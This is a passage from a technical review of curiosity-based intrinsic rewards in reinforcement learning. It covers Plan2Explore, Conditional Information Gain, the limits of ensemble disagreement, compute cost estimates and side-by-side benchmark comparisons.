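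A test with a simulated four-legged robot separates the value of planning from the value of the signal. The robot had to explore a U-shaped maze with some noise in its movements. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes. In the same number of episodes, an agent that used the same divergence but learned only from its real experience and an agent rewarded for prediction error each got about halfway.

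### Plan2Explore

MAX needs a compact description of the state, such as the positions of the robot's joints. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to camera images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, builds on Dreamer, which learns a recurrent world model and trains its policy on sequences of latent states that the model predicts.

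Plan2Explore adds five small networks to this world model. Each predicts a 1,024-number description of the next image from the latent state and an action. The variance of the five predictions is the reward, and the policy trains on it using only trajectories generated by the world model. Only the small networks form an ensemble, so the agent needs just one copy of the large world model.

Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from information gain by assuming a fixed noise variance. The term H(Y | θ) is then the same for every action, so only the entropy of the mixture matters. They replace that entropy with the variance of the means, because the mixture spreads out as the means move apart. They add that the method also applies where the noise varies, since it then measures what the agent learns about the average outcome. The variance does reflect uncertainty about the average outcome, but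 it doesn't measure the amount of information gained, which also depends on the noise. In the least-squares example, an agent that assumed a noise variance of 1 would calculate an information gain of 0.321 nats for the noisier source instead of 0.048.

Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore 20 simulated control tasks without rewards, then gave it a reward function and trained a new policy in imagination, with no further real experience. These policies generally did better than those from earlier exploration methods and almost as well as Dreamer, which had received the task reward throughout. On a one-legged hopping task, Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer. Data from a Dreamer agent that had learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards was about as poor as data from random exploration for learning to run backwards or flip, while Plan2Explore's data worked for all of these tasks.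 Each experiment used three random seeds.

They also tested a version that could plan only one step beyond states it had already visited. It used the same disagreement reward but explored less effectively, which is consistent with the maze result for MAX. *InDRiVE* (2025) has since applied latent disagreement to simulated driving, where an agent explores without a task reward before learning to drive. It prevents the ensemble's training from altering the world model, so that the reward reflects gaps in what the members have learned and not changes their training makes to the latent states.

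### Rewarding the same disagreement only once

On the chain, MAX tended to plan a loop between two uncertain states instead of a route through many. Its planner, like that of Sun and colleagues, does not account for a second visit yielding less information than the first.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, derive a reward that accounts for this, called Conditional Information Gain. They start from the information that a whole imagined rollout of T steps would provide about the parameters, which splits into one term per step:

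I(θ; s₁, …, s_T) = Σ I(θ; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1})

Each term measures what step t adds to the steps before it. Joseph and colleagues compute these terms with the same three approximations as before, now applied to the whole rollout. They treat the M members as the posterior, assume Gaussian noise with a single variance σ², and replace the mixture over entire rollouts with one Gaussian.

The covariance matrix of that Gaussian describes how the members' predictions vary together across all T steps and all d dimensions of the latent state. With M members, the part of the matrix that comes from disagreement has rank at most M − 1. This limit is another form of the log M ceiling. One step in a high-dimensional space may be enough to identify which of five members is right, after which later steps provide no more information.

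Joseph and colleagues get around this by reducing the comparison between any two steps to one number. If δₖ(t) is the difference between member k's prediction at step t and the ensemble's average, then

K(j, t) = (1/M) Σ δₖ(j) · δₖ(t)

When j = t, this is the ordinary disagreement reward. For two different steps, it is large if the members disagree in the same pattern at both, and near zero if the patterns are unrelated. The objective for the rollout is the logarithm of the determinant of K + σ²d I, where I is the identity matrix. A standard matrix factorisation, the Cholesky decomposition, divides this into a reward for each step:

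r(t) = log [ K(t, t) + σ²d − kᵀ K̃⁻¹ k ]

The vector k contains the values K(j, t) for the earlier steps, and K̃ is the part of K + σ²d I that covers those steps. The subtracted term is the share of the disagreement at step t that the earlier steps already account for.

Suppose an agent plans three readings from source A. Here d = 1, σ² = 1, and every entry of K is 1, because all three readings concern the same unknown value.

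| Planned reading | Disagreement | Conditional Information Gain reward | Exact expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Second | 1 | 0.405 | 0.203 |
| Third | 1 | 0.288 | 0.144 |

In this case, the new reward is exactly twice the information gain, because the objective omits a factor of one half. Plain disagreement gives the same reward for all three readings. More generally, Joseph and colleagues prove that an exact repeat of an earlier step earns at most log 2 more than a step with no disagreement, however strongly the members disagree about the repeat.

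The reward still doesn't distinguish A from B, because σ² is one number for the whole environment. The agent estimates σ² from the average squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction. This error includes ignorance as well as noise, so the estimate tends to be too high, which weakens the discount for repeats.

Reducing each comparison to one number also breaks the link to information gain in high dimensions. In a rollout of 15 unrelated steps, each as uncertain as a first reading from A, half the total reward would be 5.2 nats above its minimum, but five members can provide at most 1.6 nats. In effect, the objective treats each new pattern of disagreement as a separate unknown. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is no longer an upper bound on information gain. They prove that it never falls when disagreement rises and that it has diminishing returns, which may be enough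 for planning. In their benchmarks, it explored better overall than Plan2Explore with an identical ensemble.

### When the members agree and are wrong

Low disagreement is evidence of knowledge only if the members would have disagreed without that knowledge. Members trained on the same targets can agree even when they know little. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) uses an ensemble of five members that predict future reward instead of the next state. Because the members learned from shared targets, the variance between them shrank to about 10⁻⁷ in one environment and 10⁻⁸ in another. Furutanpey and Dustdar had expected the variance to underestimate uncertainty, and their agent relies on a visit count for its curiosity reward.

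Members can also agree because none of them represents what the agent needs to learn. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a world model that describes images with frozen features, the outputs of a vision network that is no longer trained. They trained three predictors on different samples of data from Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. They then changed the physics partway through each of 200 test runs and compared each run with an unchanged copy.

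When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. A lighting change that did not affect the physics raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual value. The predictors received three successive frames but made almost no use of how the block moved between them. Friction was constant in their training data, so learning to detect it would not have improved their predictions there.

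Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied members wouldn't fix this, because different initial weights can't create a distinction that none of the predictors' inputs or computations preserve in a usable form. The frozen features did contain evidence of the slippery floor, so the problem was mainly that the predictors hadn't learned to use it. This is the ensemble equivalent of a wrong model class, which also makes exact information gain misleading. Prediction error has an advantage here because it compares the prediction with what happened. It roughly doubled on the slippery floor, even when measured in the model's own features.

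The experiment was limited to one task, three ensemble members and about 5% of the published model's training steps, and no agent explored with the signal. Under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's position was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead. It fell to 0.22 for predictions 15 steps ahead, the length of the rollouts that Conditional Information Gain uses for planning.

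A curious agent also relies on disagreement in unfamiliar states, where the evidence that it tracks prediction error is weakest. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked prediction errors well only near the training data. For five predictors on frozen features, Khan and Šiljak quote Vakalis's rank correlations as 0.678 for states that a task policy visits and 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, for states reached by random actions. An agent may need only a rough signal to leave familiar states, but these results give little reason to trust the finer ranking of the unfamiliar states it then reaches.

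Disagreement can also understate a world model's error during long imagined rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used four control tasks to test the recurrent type of world model that Plan2Explore uses, with an ensemble of five one-step predictors. Rollouts that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards states like those in the training data. The predictors then agreed again, even as the imagined states moved further from what would really have happened. A policy trained on such rollouts would therefore receive too little reward for heading towards unfamiliar states.

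Berger and colleagues describe their pictures of this drift as observations rather than definitive findings, and the drift may depend on the type of model. In Khan and Šiljak's frozen-feature model, disagreement kept growing over 50 imagined steps, but it became a poor guide to which predictions were worst.

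## What does each signal cost to compute?

An agent that uses a curiosity signal has to compute a reward for each transition, train any extra models the reward requires, keep those models in memory, and collect enough data for the signal to become reliable. Few papers time any of this, but counting arithmetic operations gives a rough comparison.

### Counting in units of one world model

Let P be the number of parameters in one world model. A forward pass, which turns a state and an action into a prediction, takes about 2P operations, because each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 4P, because each layer computes two products of the same size as in the forward pass, one for the gradient of its weights and one for the gradient it passes back to the previous layer. Training on one example takes both passes,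 or about 6P operations.

All the entries in this table are estimates made on that basis.

| Signal | Reward per transition | Training per example | Parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 2P | 6P | P |
| Weight change | 6P | included in the reward | P |
| Prediction gain, stored older model | 4P | 6P | 2P |
| Prediction gain, fresh update per observation | 8P | 6P | 2P |
| VIME | 6P per weight sample | 6P per weight sample | 2P |
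| Ensemble of M members | 2PM | 6PM | PM |

If the agent has stored an older model, computing prediction gain takes one forward pass through that model and one through the current model. If the agent instead measures the gain from a fresh update, it predicts, computes a gradient, changes the weights, predicts again and then restores the original weights from a copy. When the update step is small, the gain is close to the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so the agent could skip the second prediction and use only 6P operations. Weight change needs no separate training because the update used to compute the reward also trains the model.

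Some of these figures are low. The optimiser's own arithmetic hardly matters when a whole batch shares one update, but an agent that updates on single observations repeats it for each one, which adds about 2P for plain gradient descent and more than 10P for Adam. VIME's figure is low because Houthooft and colleagues sample the total input to each unit instead of sampling each weight. This makes the gradients less noisy, but every layer then needs a second product for the variances, which roughly doubles the count.

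### VIME's network as an example

For the HalfCheetah task, Houthooft and colleagues used a world model with 26 inputs (20 for the state and 6 for the action), two hidden layers of 64 units and 20 outputs. With one bias per unit, the number of parameters is

(26 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 20 + 20) = 7,188

If every signal used this network and VIME's schedule of 5,000 new transitions and 5,000 training examples per epoch, the estimates would be:

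| Signal | Reward operations per transition | Reward and training operations per epoch | Parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 14,376 | 0.29 billion | 7,188 |
| Weight change | 43,128 | 0.22 billion | 7,188 |
| Prediction gain, stored older model | 28,752 | 0.36 billion | 14,376 |
| Prediction gain, fresh update | 57,504 | 0.50 billion | 14,376 |
| VIME, ten samples | 431,280 | 4.31 billion | 14,376 |
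| Ensemble of five | 71,880 | 1.44 billion | 35,940 |

VIME takes 15 times as many operations per epoch as prediction error and three times as many as an ensemble of five. But a modern graphics processor could in principle do all of VIME's arithmetic for an epoch in well under a second.

The models also need very little memory at this size. Training five members requires storing about 108,000 numbers, including Adam's two running averages per parameter. Holding the pool of 100,000 past transitions takes 4.6 million numbers, at 46 per transition. Achiam and Sastry used a pool of 5 million transitions for the same task.

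### Why operation counts don't predict running time

Processors work fastest when they apply the same weights to many inputs at once. The forward passes for 5,000 transitions become one large matrix product per layer, and the processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for all 5,000 transitions.

Ordinary training keeps this advantage because it needs only the sum of the gradients over a batch, which again takes one matrix product per layer. VIME needs a separate gradient for each transition. For 5,000 transitions and 14,376 means and standard deviations, that is about 72 million numbers instead of 14,376. The arithmetic is much the same, but the processor has to write and read far more numbers. In 2017, Achiam and Sastry knew of no deep learning toolkit that could compute these gradients efficiently in parallel, so each transition needed its own forward and backward pass. Newer toolkits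 such as JAX can compute them all in a single call, but this doesn't remove the extra memory traffic.

Computing prediction gain with a fresh update gives each transition its own version of the weights, so the predictions made after the update can't share a weight matrix. If the agent keeps every update and builds on it, it has to process the transitions one after another.

Ensembles avoid both difficulties. The members don't depend on each other's results, so the processor can run them in parallel or stack their weights and process them in one call. A network with 7,188 parameters leaves most of a graphics processor idle, so five such networks may take hardly longer to run than one, even though they require five times as many operations.

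### Measured times

Achiam and Sastry timed VIME's published code against their own surprisal bonus on HalfCheetah. They used a laptop with a four-core processor and averaged five runs.

| Time in seconds | VIME | Surprisal | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 232 | 30 | 13 |
| Reaching iteration 15 | 381 | 203 | 111 |
| Extra time per iteration | 18.0 | 6.1 | – |

The last row subtracts the time without a bonus and divides by 15, which gives the threefold difference that Achiam and Sastry report. This figure is right only if the time to 15 iterations excludes initialisation. If it includes initialisation, VIME's extra time over all 15 iterations falls to 51 seconds and surprisal's to 75, which makes VIME the faster of the two.

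On the first reading, a factor of three is much smaller than expected from the operation count. VIME's world model is more complex than Achiam and Sastry's, but the two took nearly the same time to train. Achiam and Sastry attribute this to the different training algorithms. Theirs takes a second-order step, which involves approximately solving a large system of equations. The remaining difference of 178 seconds must then come from computing the rewards. That is 2.4 milliseconds for each of the 75,000 transitions, at a rate of about 180 million operations per second, which is well below 1% of what such a processor can do. Most of VIME's extra time was therefore overhead from handling transitions separately.

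Achiam and Sastry also derive how large the difference could become. Let t_f and t_b be the times for a forward and a backward pass, and let k be the number of forward passes that one processor thread can run at once. For N transitions on n threads, the rewards take

surprisal: N t_f / (k n)

VIME: N (t_f + t_b) / n

If the forward and backward passes take equally long, surprisal is 2k times faster to compute. If the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, as the operation count implies, surprisal is 3k times faster.

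Xu and colleagues' reward also uses ten weight samples but no gradient, so it needs about 20P per transition, compared with 60P for VIME. Their method ran much faster than VIME on MountainCar, which they attribute to the gradient that VIME computes at every step.

These differences matter less when transitions take longer to collect. On the laptop, an iteration took 25.4 seconds with VIME and 13.5 with surprisal, so VIME would have to solve the task in about half as many iterations to finish at the same time. On a real robot that needed one second per action, 5,000 transitions would take 83 minutes, and VIME's extra 18 seconds would hardly be noticeable.

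### Small heads on a shared encoder

An ensemble takes much less computation if its members share most of their parameters. Suppose M members share an encoder with E parameters, and each adds a small network, or head, with h parameters. A forward pass through all the members then takes 2(E + Mh) operations, instead of 2M(E + h) with separate encoders.

Joseph and colleagues use five heads for Conditional Information Gain, their reward that discounts repeated disagreement within an imagined rollout. Each head has four hidden layers of 400 units and, for image tasks, predicts 1,536 numbers. If it takes the whole latent state as input, it has about 1.75 million parameters. If the heads share a world model of, say, 20 million parameters, going from one head to five raises the total from about 22 million to 29 million, an increase of about a third. Five complete copies of the world model and head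 would have about 109 million. However, heads that share an encoder can't disagree about anything it leaves out.

Conditional Information Gain adds two steps to the ordinary disagreement reward: comparing every pair of steps in the rollout, and the Cholesky decomposition. For a rollout of T steps, the comparisons take on the order of T²Md operations, where d is the number of predicted values, and the decomposition takes on the order of T³. With T = 15, M = 5 and d = 1,536, the estimates are:

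| Step | Operations per rollout |
|---|---|
| Forward passes through the five heads | 260 million |
| Comparing all pairs of steps | 3.5 million |
| Cholesky decomposition | about 1,000 |

The two extra steps take negligible computation next to the forward passes, as Joseph and colleagues say. The formula given for the forward passes, on the order of TMd, makes them appear to take one-fifteenth as much computation as the comparisons because it leaves out the heads' hidden layers, which account for most of the computation.

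Joseph and colleagues found that their reward needed less than 1% more operations than Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble, but about 10% more running time. They attribute this gap to the type of graphics processor and how well the software optimises the code, and expect better engineering to narrow it. The decomposition probably contributes, because it runs its steps in order on matrices too small to keep the processor busy. A typical run took about 20 hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The 420 runs in the main comparison took about 8,400 hours of processor time.

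They also warn that the cubic step, the decomposition, may become prohibitive in episodes of hundreds of steps. By the same count, the comparisons would become a burden first. At about 1,100 steps, the comparisons would need as many operations as the forward passes, while the decomposition would need only a few per cent as many.

When an agent learns from imagined rollouts, the number of rewards it computes can matter more than the compute each one takes. Joseph and colleagues' agent makes ten updates after every 100 real steps, each on a batch of 50 sequences of 50 states. If it starts a 15-step rollout from every state in a batch, it computes 375,000 rewards per 100 real steps, or 3,750 per real step. A model-free agent rewarded for prediction error computes one reward per real step.

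### Costs without timings

Hou and colleagues state that Learning Progress Monitoring takes a modest amount of computation, similar to subtracting predicted noise and much less than an ensemble. They give no timings, but their layer sizes allow a partial check. In the handwritten-digit test, the world model has about 3.08 million parameters (P), and the second network, which predicts the world model's error, has 0.24 million. The second network therefore adds 8%, and the reward takes about 2.2P operations per transition. Running both the current and previous world models would take 4P. The claim is plausible, at least for networks of these proportions.

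Elmoznino and colleagues likewise assert that gradient updates within each trajectory make learning progress impractical at scale. Their in-context learner avoids these updates, but the version of its reward that sums improvements over later observations needs a second set of predictions for each observation, with that observation masked. For T observations, that makes T(T − 1)/2 extra predictions, even if the network reuses its computation for the earlier part of the history. The eight guesses in Mastermind require 28 predictions on top of the original eight. A trajectory of 1,000 observations would require about 500 times as many predictions as surprisal does. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards become intractable for an agent that learns continuously online.

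### Data before the signal is reliable

A signal that needs little computation is not much use if the agent has to collect a lot of data before it can rely on the result. An exact Bayesian agent with a correct prior can rely on its information gain from the first reading, but an agent that subtracts noise has to estimate the noise first, which takes many readings.

Many methods also have a fixed waiting period. Learning Progress Monitoring gives no reward until its queue of past errors is full (100 entries in the maze test and 128 in the Atari games). VIME's pool must hold at least 500 transitions, and Joseph and colleagues' agent starts with 5,000 random steps.

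Hou and colleagues measured how quickly two signals settled when one kind of image transition was predictable and the other was random. Over five runs, Learning Progress Monitoring fell to about zero for both kinds after roughly 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps and favoured one kind until then. This is useful evidence about resistance to noise, but a fast fall to zero is not enough by itself, because a signal that was always zero would settle even faster.

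A good signal can make up for the computation it adds by reducing the number of steps the agent needs. Xu and colleagues ran a simple test in which the only reward was at one point on a plane. An agent without a curiosity signal took 2,059,459 steps to find it, and an agent with their signal took 26,663. Each step with the signal could therefore have used 77 times as much computation without increasing the total. However, they ran each agent only once, and random exploration is at its worst in a task like this.

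Adding members to an ensemble takes more computation, but it makes the estimate of disagreement less noisy without new transitions. Noise subtraction, by contrast, needs more readings to improve its estimate of the noise.

### Very large models

The ratios in the first table don't depend on P, but they matter more in practice as models grow. Five tiny networks can share a processor that would otherwise be mostly idle. A model with 10 billion parameters already fills its hardware, so five copies take about five times as long or need five times as many processors.

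Memory also becomes a serious constraint. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take 20 gigabytes. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 gigabytes for one model and 800 for an ensemble of five. Each separate gradient would take another 20 gigabytes, so storing one for each of 5,000 transitions, which is easy with VIME's small network, would take 100 terabytes.

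Language models show what this would mean in practice. In reinforcement learning, generating a response takes about 2P operations per token (a word or part of a word), and training on it takes about 6P. Suppose a curiosity signal used a world model as large as the language model and trained it on the same tokens:

- A fresh update for each response would add 14P per token for rewards and training, making the total almost three times as large.
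- Five full ensemble members would add 40P for rewards and training, making the total six times as large.
- VIME with ten weight samples would add 120P, making it 16 times as large.

A fresh update is less wasteful here than in HalfCheetah, because a single response may contain thousands of tokens, enough to keep the processor busy. Even so, a surprisal reward has the advantage of needing almost no extra computation, because it uses the probabilities the language model already calculates for every token as it writes.

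*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists intrinsic motivation as one of five exploration strategies for training language models to reason. Some recent methods take relatively little compute. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) bases its curiosity reward on the average probability of the tokens in each reasoning step, giving more reward when that probability is low. A penalty stops a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating. The reward needs no second model, but it measures something different from the surprisal of an observation. The tokens are the agent's own actions, so a low probability means the model wrote something unusual for it, whether or not it learned anything.

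*CDE* (2025) rejects a bonus based on counts of similar reasoning patterns, partly because it requires too much computation for high-dimensional text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. It instead uses one signal from the language model's probabilities and another from the variance among several heads of the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The second signal is a form of ensemble disagreement, but about reward instead of what happens next. The heads are small and share a network, which keeps the computation manageable.

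*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adapts random network distillation. Applying it to every token would require a forward pass and a predictor update each time, which the paper calls prohibitive. The paper's method, IMAGINE, instead computes one reward for each complete response.

How much compute the token-level version needs depends on how the networks get their input. Suppose the predictor and the random network each have 10 million parameters and use features that a 7-billion-parameter language model has already computed. Computing the reward and updating the predictor then takes about 80 million operations per token, less than 1% of the 14 billion needed to generate the token. But if the networks have to read the response from the beginning for every token, they process about 2 million tokens for a 2,000-token response, and the compute grows with the square of the response's length.

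## How do the signals compare when tested side by side?

Most of the experiments described so far were run by the researchers who introduced the signal, in environments they chose, so the scores are hard to compare. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five earlier surveys that sort intrinsic rewards into categories without testing them in a common framework. A comparison is more informative if only the reward changes and the environments, policy learner and amount of experience stay the same. A signal can still do well or badly depending on whether it is scored by coverage (how many places the agent visited), model accuracy (how well it learned about them) or task reward (whether the exploration was useful).

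### Small environments with exact rewards

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) avoided the difficulties of neural networks by using environments with only 100 states. Their agents learned transition probabilities by counting and replanned after every step, so neither a weak world model nor slow policy learning can explain a poor result. The paper compares six rewards, including surprisal, information gain and novelty, which is higher for states the agent has visited less often. Its information gain compares the agent's predictions of the next state before and after an observation, so it is closer to Little and Sommer's measure than to a divergence between posteriors.

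The environments consist of corridors and small rooms. Some are sink rooms, which have 50 extra connections leading in, so agents keep ending up there, and others are source rooms, which have 50 extra connections leading out. In a stochastic room, every action takes the agent to a random neighbouring state. Gruaz and colleagues scored each agent on how many states it had missed, how accurate its estimated transition probabilities were and how evenly it had spread its visits.

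Over 135 variants of these environments, information gain was the best reward on average for finding states and for model accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. But the ranking depended heavily on the layout. In one series of environments with a small sink, novelty was among the best rewards when the other states formed a line, but among the worst for discovery and model accuracy when they branched like a tree. The novelty-driven agent headed for rarely visited states and left some actions untried, so it missed whole branches. Adding more connections to the sink favored novelty, because an agent that tries every action keeps falling in.

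Surprisal did almost as well as information gain on discovery and model accuracy. For an agent that acted at random while learning, the two rewards had a correlation of at least 0.87. Early on, both rewards come mostly from trying an action for the first time. Before the agent tries an action, it gives each of the 100 states a probability of 0.01, so the first outcome has a surprisal of 4.61 nats and an information gain of 0.65. If the second outcome is the same, surprisal falls to 0.68 nats and information gain to 0.06. The agents differed later, when the surprisal agent began to spend much of its time in the stochastic room and the information-gain agent acted more and more randomly as its reward vanished.

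Gruaz and colleagues also tested whether the exploration helped with a task. Information gain did best when a reward was present from the start, and when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told its location. Novelty did best when the reward appeared without an announcement, because an agent that regularly visits every state finds it sooner. A mixture weighted 75% toward information gain and 25% toward novelty was close to the best in all three cases.

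Gruaz and colleagues tuned how randomly each agent acted, separately for every combination of reward, score and type of environment, which took 90 settings in the main comparison. They tuned against the true score, which gave the agents help that a real agent wouldn't have, so the results show how well each reward works at its best.

Even perfect tuning would not make any of the standard rewards reliable in every environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) scores a policy by how well its experience can substitute for what the agent would have seen under other policies. The paper constructs a simple environment and tests particular count-based, prediction-error, information-gain and empowerment objectives, the last of which reward an agent for having many options with predictable outcomes. For each objective, a policy that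 maximises it scores worse than some other available policy.

### Learning progress against disagreement

In larger environments, comparisons have to use approximations to information gain. Hou and colleagues tested Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards a transition when the world model predicts it better than the previous model typically did. Two of the methods they compared it with, EDT and EME, base their rewards on distances between observations or states.

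One test used a continuous version of Mountain Car without its usual reward. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. These are the results for five seeds:

| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
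|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |

Noise clearly ruins prediction error, but the test doesn't show whether learning progress or disagreement is better under noise. With noise, learning progress leads disagreement by 6.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.9 if the spreads are standard deviations. Without noise, disagreement leads by 14.7 points, with a standard error of 4.2 on the same assumption. The evidence that disagreement is better without noise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that learning progress is better with it. Hou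 and colleagues emphasise that noise reduced learning progress's coverage by only 12%, compared with 33% for disagreement, but part of that difference arises because learning progress had lower coverage to begin with.

Noise subtraction covered only a third of the bins even when there was no noise to subtract. Its predicted variance may have included error from what the model had not yet learned, which would leave the agent with little reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that their method was sensitive to its settings, so the low coverage may be due more to the settings than to the idea.

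The second test counted how many of the 2,176 places in a three-dimensional maze each method visited, averaged over ten runs. One version of the maze had no noise, one had a wall of random pixels in the middle room, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions, with 1,434 for the wall and 1,340 for the photographs. Without noise, EDT visited the most, with 1,276. The reported average for Learning Progress Monitoring over the three versions is 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 without noise.

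The agent covered about 165 more places with the noisy wall than without it. There is no obvious reason for useless noise to help, and this gap is larger than the method's average lead of 95 places over its nearest rival, so some of that lead may be chance.

The Atari tests scored agents by game points and trained them with PPO, a common policy learner, for every reward. Hou and colleagues ran Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down with and without noise, which came from an action that shows a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six cases. With noise, its score fell by less than 5% in Space Invaders and Up'n Down and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. The figure's caption gives 128 seeds, which would mean 768 training runs for each method, far more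 than in the other tests.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. In a grid world where the agent has to cross lava, Learning Progress Monitoring did about as well as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and both beat the other methods. None of these tests includes the simpler method of storing the previous world model and comparing its error with the new one's. The tests therefore support using learning progress as a reward, but they don't show that it requires a second network to predict the old model's error.

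### Twelve tasks with the same world model

Joseph and colleagues held more of the agent fixed. Every method in their comparison used the same DreamerV2 world model, policy learner and training schedule, and learned its policy from imagined rollouts. They compared Conditional Information Gain, their version of disagreement with a discount for repeats, with six other rewards:

- Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble of five predictors without the discount
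- the Intrinsic Curiosity Module
- random network distillation
- APT, which rewards states that lie far from others in the latent space and so approximates the entropy of the states visited
- E3B, which rewards features unlike those from earlier in the same episode
- the product of the E3B and Plan2Explore rewards

The agents never received a task reward. In three MiniGrid grid-world tasks, the score was the number of episodes in which the agent happened to solve the task. In the other tasks, which involve a four-legged robot or a robot arm, the score was the share of possible places, arrangements or subtasks that the agent had covered. Five of the tasks also had a noisy version, but the total is twelve only if the two columns below are counted separately. Each result comes from five seeds.

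| Task | Best without noise | Best with noise |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom: pass through seven rooms | Conditional Information Gain | Conditional Information Gain |
| KeyCorridor: fetch a key to reach an object | Conditional Information Gain and APT | Conditional Information Gain |
| ObstructedMaze: find hidden keys and clear blocked doors | APT | Conditional Information Gain |
| AntMaze: walk through a maze | Conditional Information Gain | Conditional Information Gain |
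| Puzzle: press buttons that also switch their neighbours | Conditional Information Gain, APT and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module | E3B × Plan2Explore |
| Cube-Triple: rearrange three cubes | Conditional Information Gain | not tested |
| Scene: operate buttons, a drawer, a window and a block | Plan2Explore and random network distillation | not tested |

The clearest result came from the noisy grid worlds, where using the "drop" action, which was useless in these tasks, randomly changed the colours of the floor or of an added orb. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept solving the tasks, and Conditional Information Gain did better in all three. The success rates of the other five methods fell to almost zero. These included the product of E3B and Plan2Explore, so having an ensemble in the reward was not enough to prevent this. APT had solved ObstructedMaze without noise about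 twice as often as Conditional Information Gain, but it lost this advantage when noise was added.

The AntMaze results suggest that ensemble disagreement is not fully immune to this noise, although Joseph and colleagues argue that it is immune by construction. In AntMaze, the wall colours changed whenever one of the robot's ordinary controls passed a threshold. Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore used the same ensemble, but the former kept nearly all its coverage while the latter lost a noticeable part. Disagreement about random outcomes takes time to fade, and changing images can also make it harder for the world model to represent where the robot is.

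The grid worlds also show why coverage is an imperfect score. Joseph and colleagues measured how evenly each agent spread its visits within an episode. APT and E3B spread them most evenly, but E3B had some of the lowest success counts in every task. In the noisy ObstructedMaze, APT spread its visits most evenly but almost never succeeded. In Puzzle, APT covered about as many button patterns as Conditional Information Gain but needed roughly ten times as many button presses.

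Over all twelve tasks, Conditional Information Gain had the highest mean, median and interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results). Its estimated probability of outscoring each other method on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79. These results depend on the choice of tasks. Five of the twelve have added noise, so a method that matched the best score on the seven quiet tasks but scored zero on the noisy ones would have a mean of only 0.58.

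Joseph and colleagues ran an ablation in AntMaze, removing one component of the reward at a time to see which ones matter. When they kept the full covariance matrix instead of reducing each comparison between steps to one number, coverage stopped rising early in training. This fits the limit on how much information five ensemble members can represent. Without the discount for repeated disagreement, the agent still learned but took longer. The noise term made no clear difference on its own.

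The ablation doesn't fully explain why Conditional Information Gain outperformed Plan2Explore. The versions without the discount still take the logarithm of disagreement, which Plan2Explore doesn't. Either the discount or the logarithm could be responsible for the result in MultiRoom, where Conditional Information Gain had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore.

### Explore first, learn a task later

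An older benchmark, *URLB* (the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), tests whether exploration prepares an agent for tasks it hasn't yet received. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn one of 12 tasks with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm. Its score was its task reward relative to that of an agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps.

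Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods over ten seeds, using the same policy learner for all of them and tuning each method's own settings. Three of the methods, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, disagreement and random network distillation, used signals that measure knowledge. Two others, APT and ProtoRL, maximised the entropy of visited states, and the rest learned distinct skills.

The best methods reached only 40–70% of the reference score. When the agents received exact positions and speeds, APT and ProtoRL did best, and starting from random weights was competitive with most methods. When they received images, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did best, ahead of the newer disagreement method. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance on the later task stayed the same or got worse as the exploration phase grew longer.

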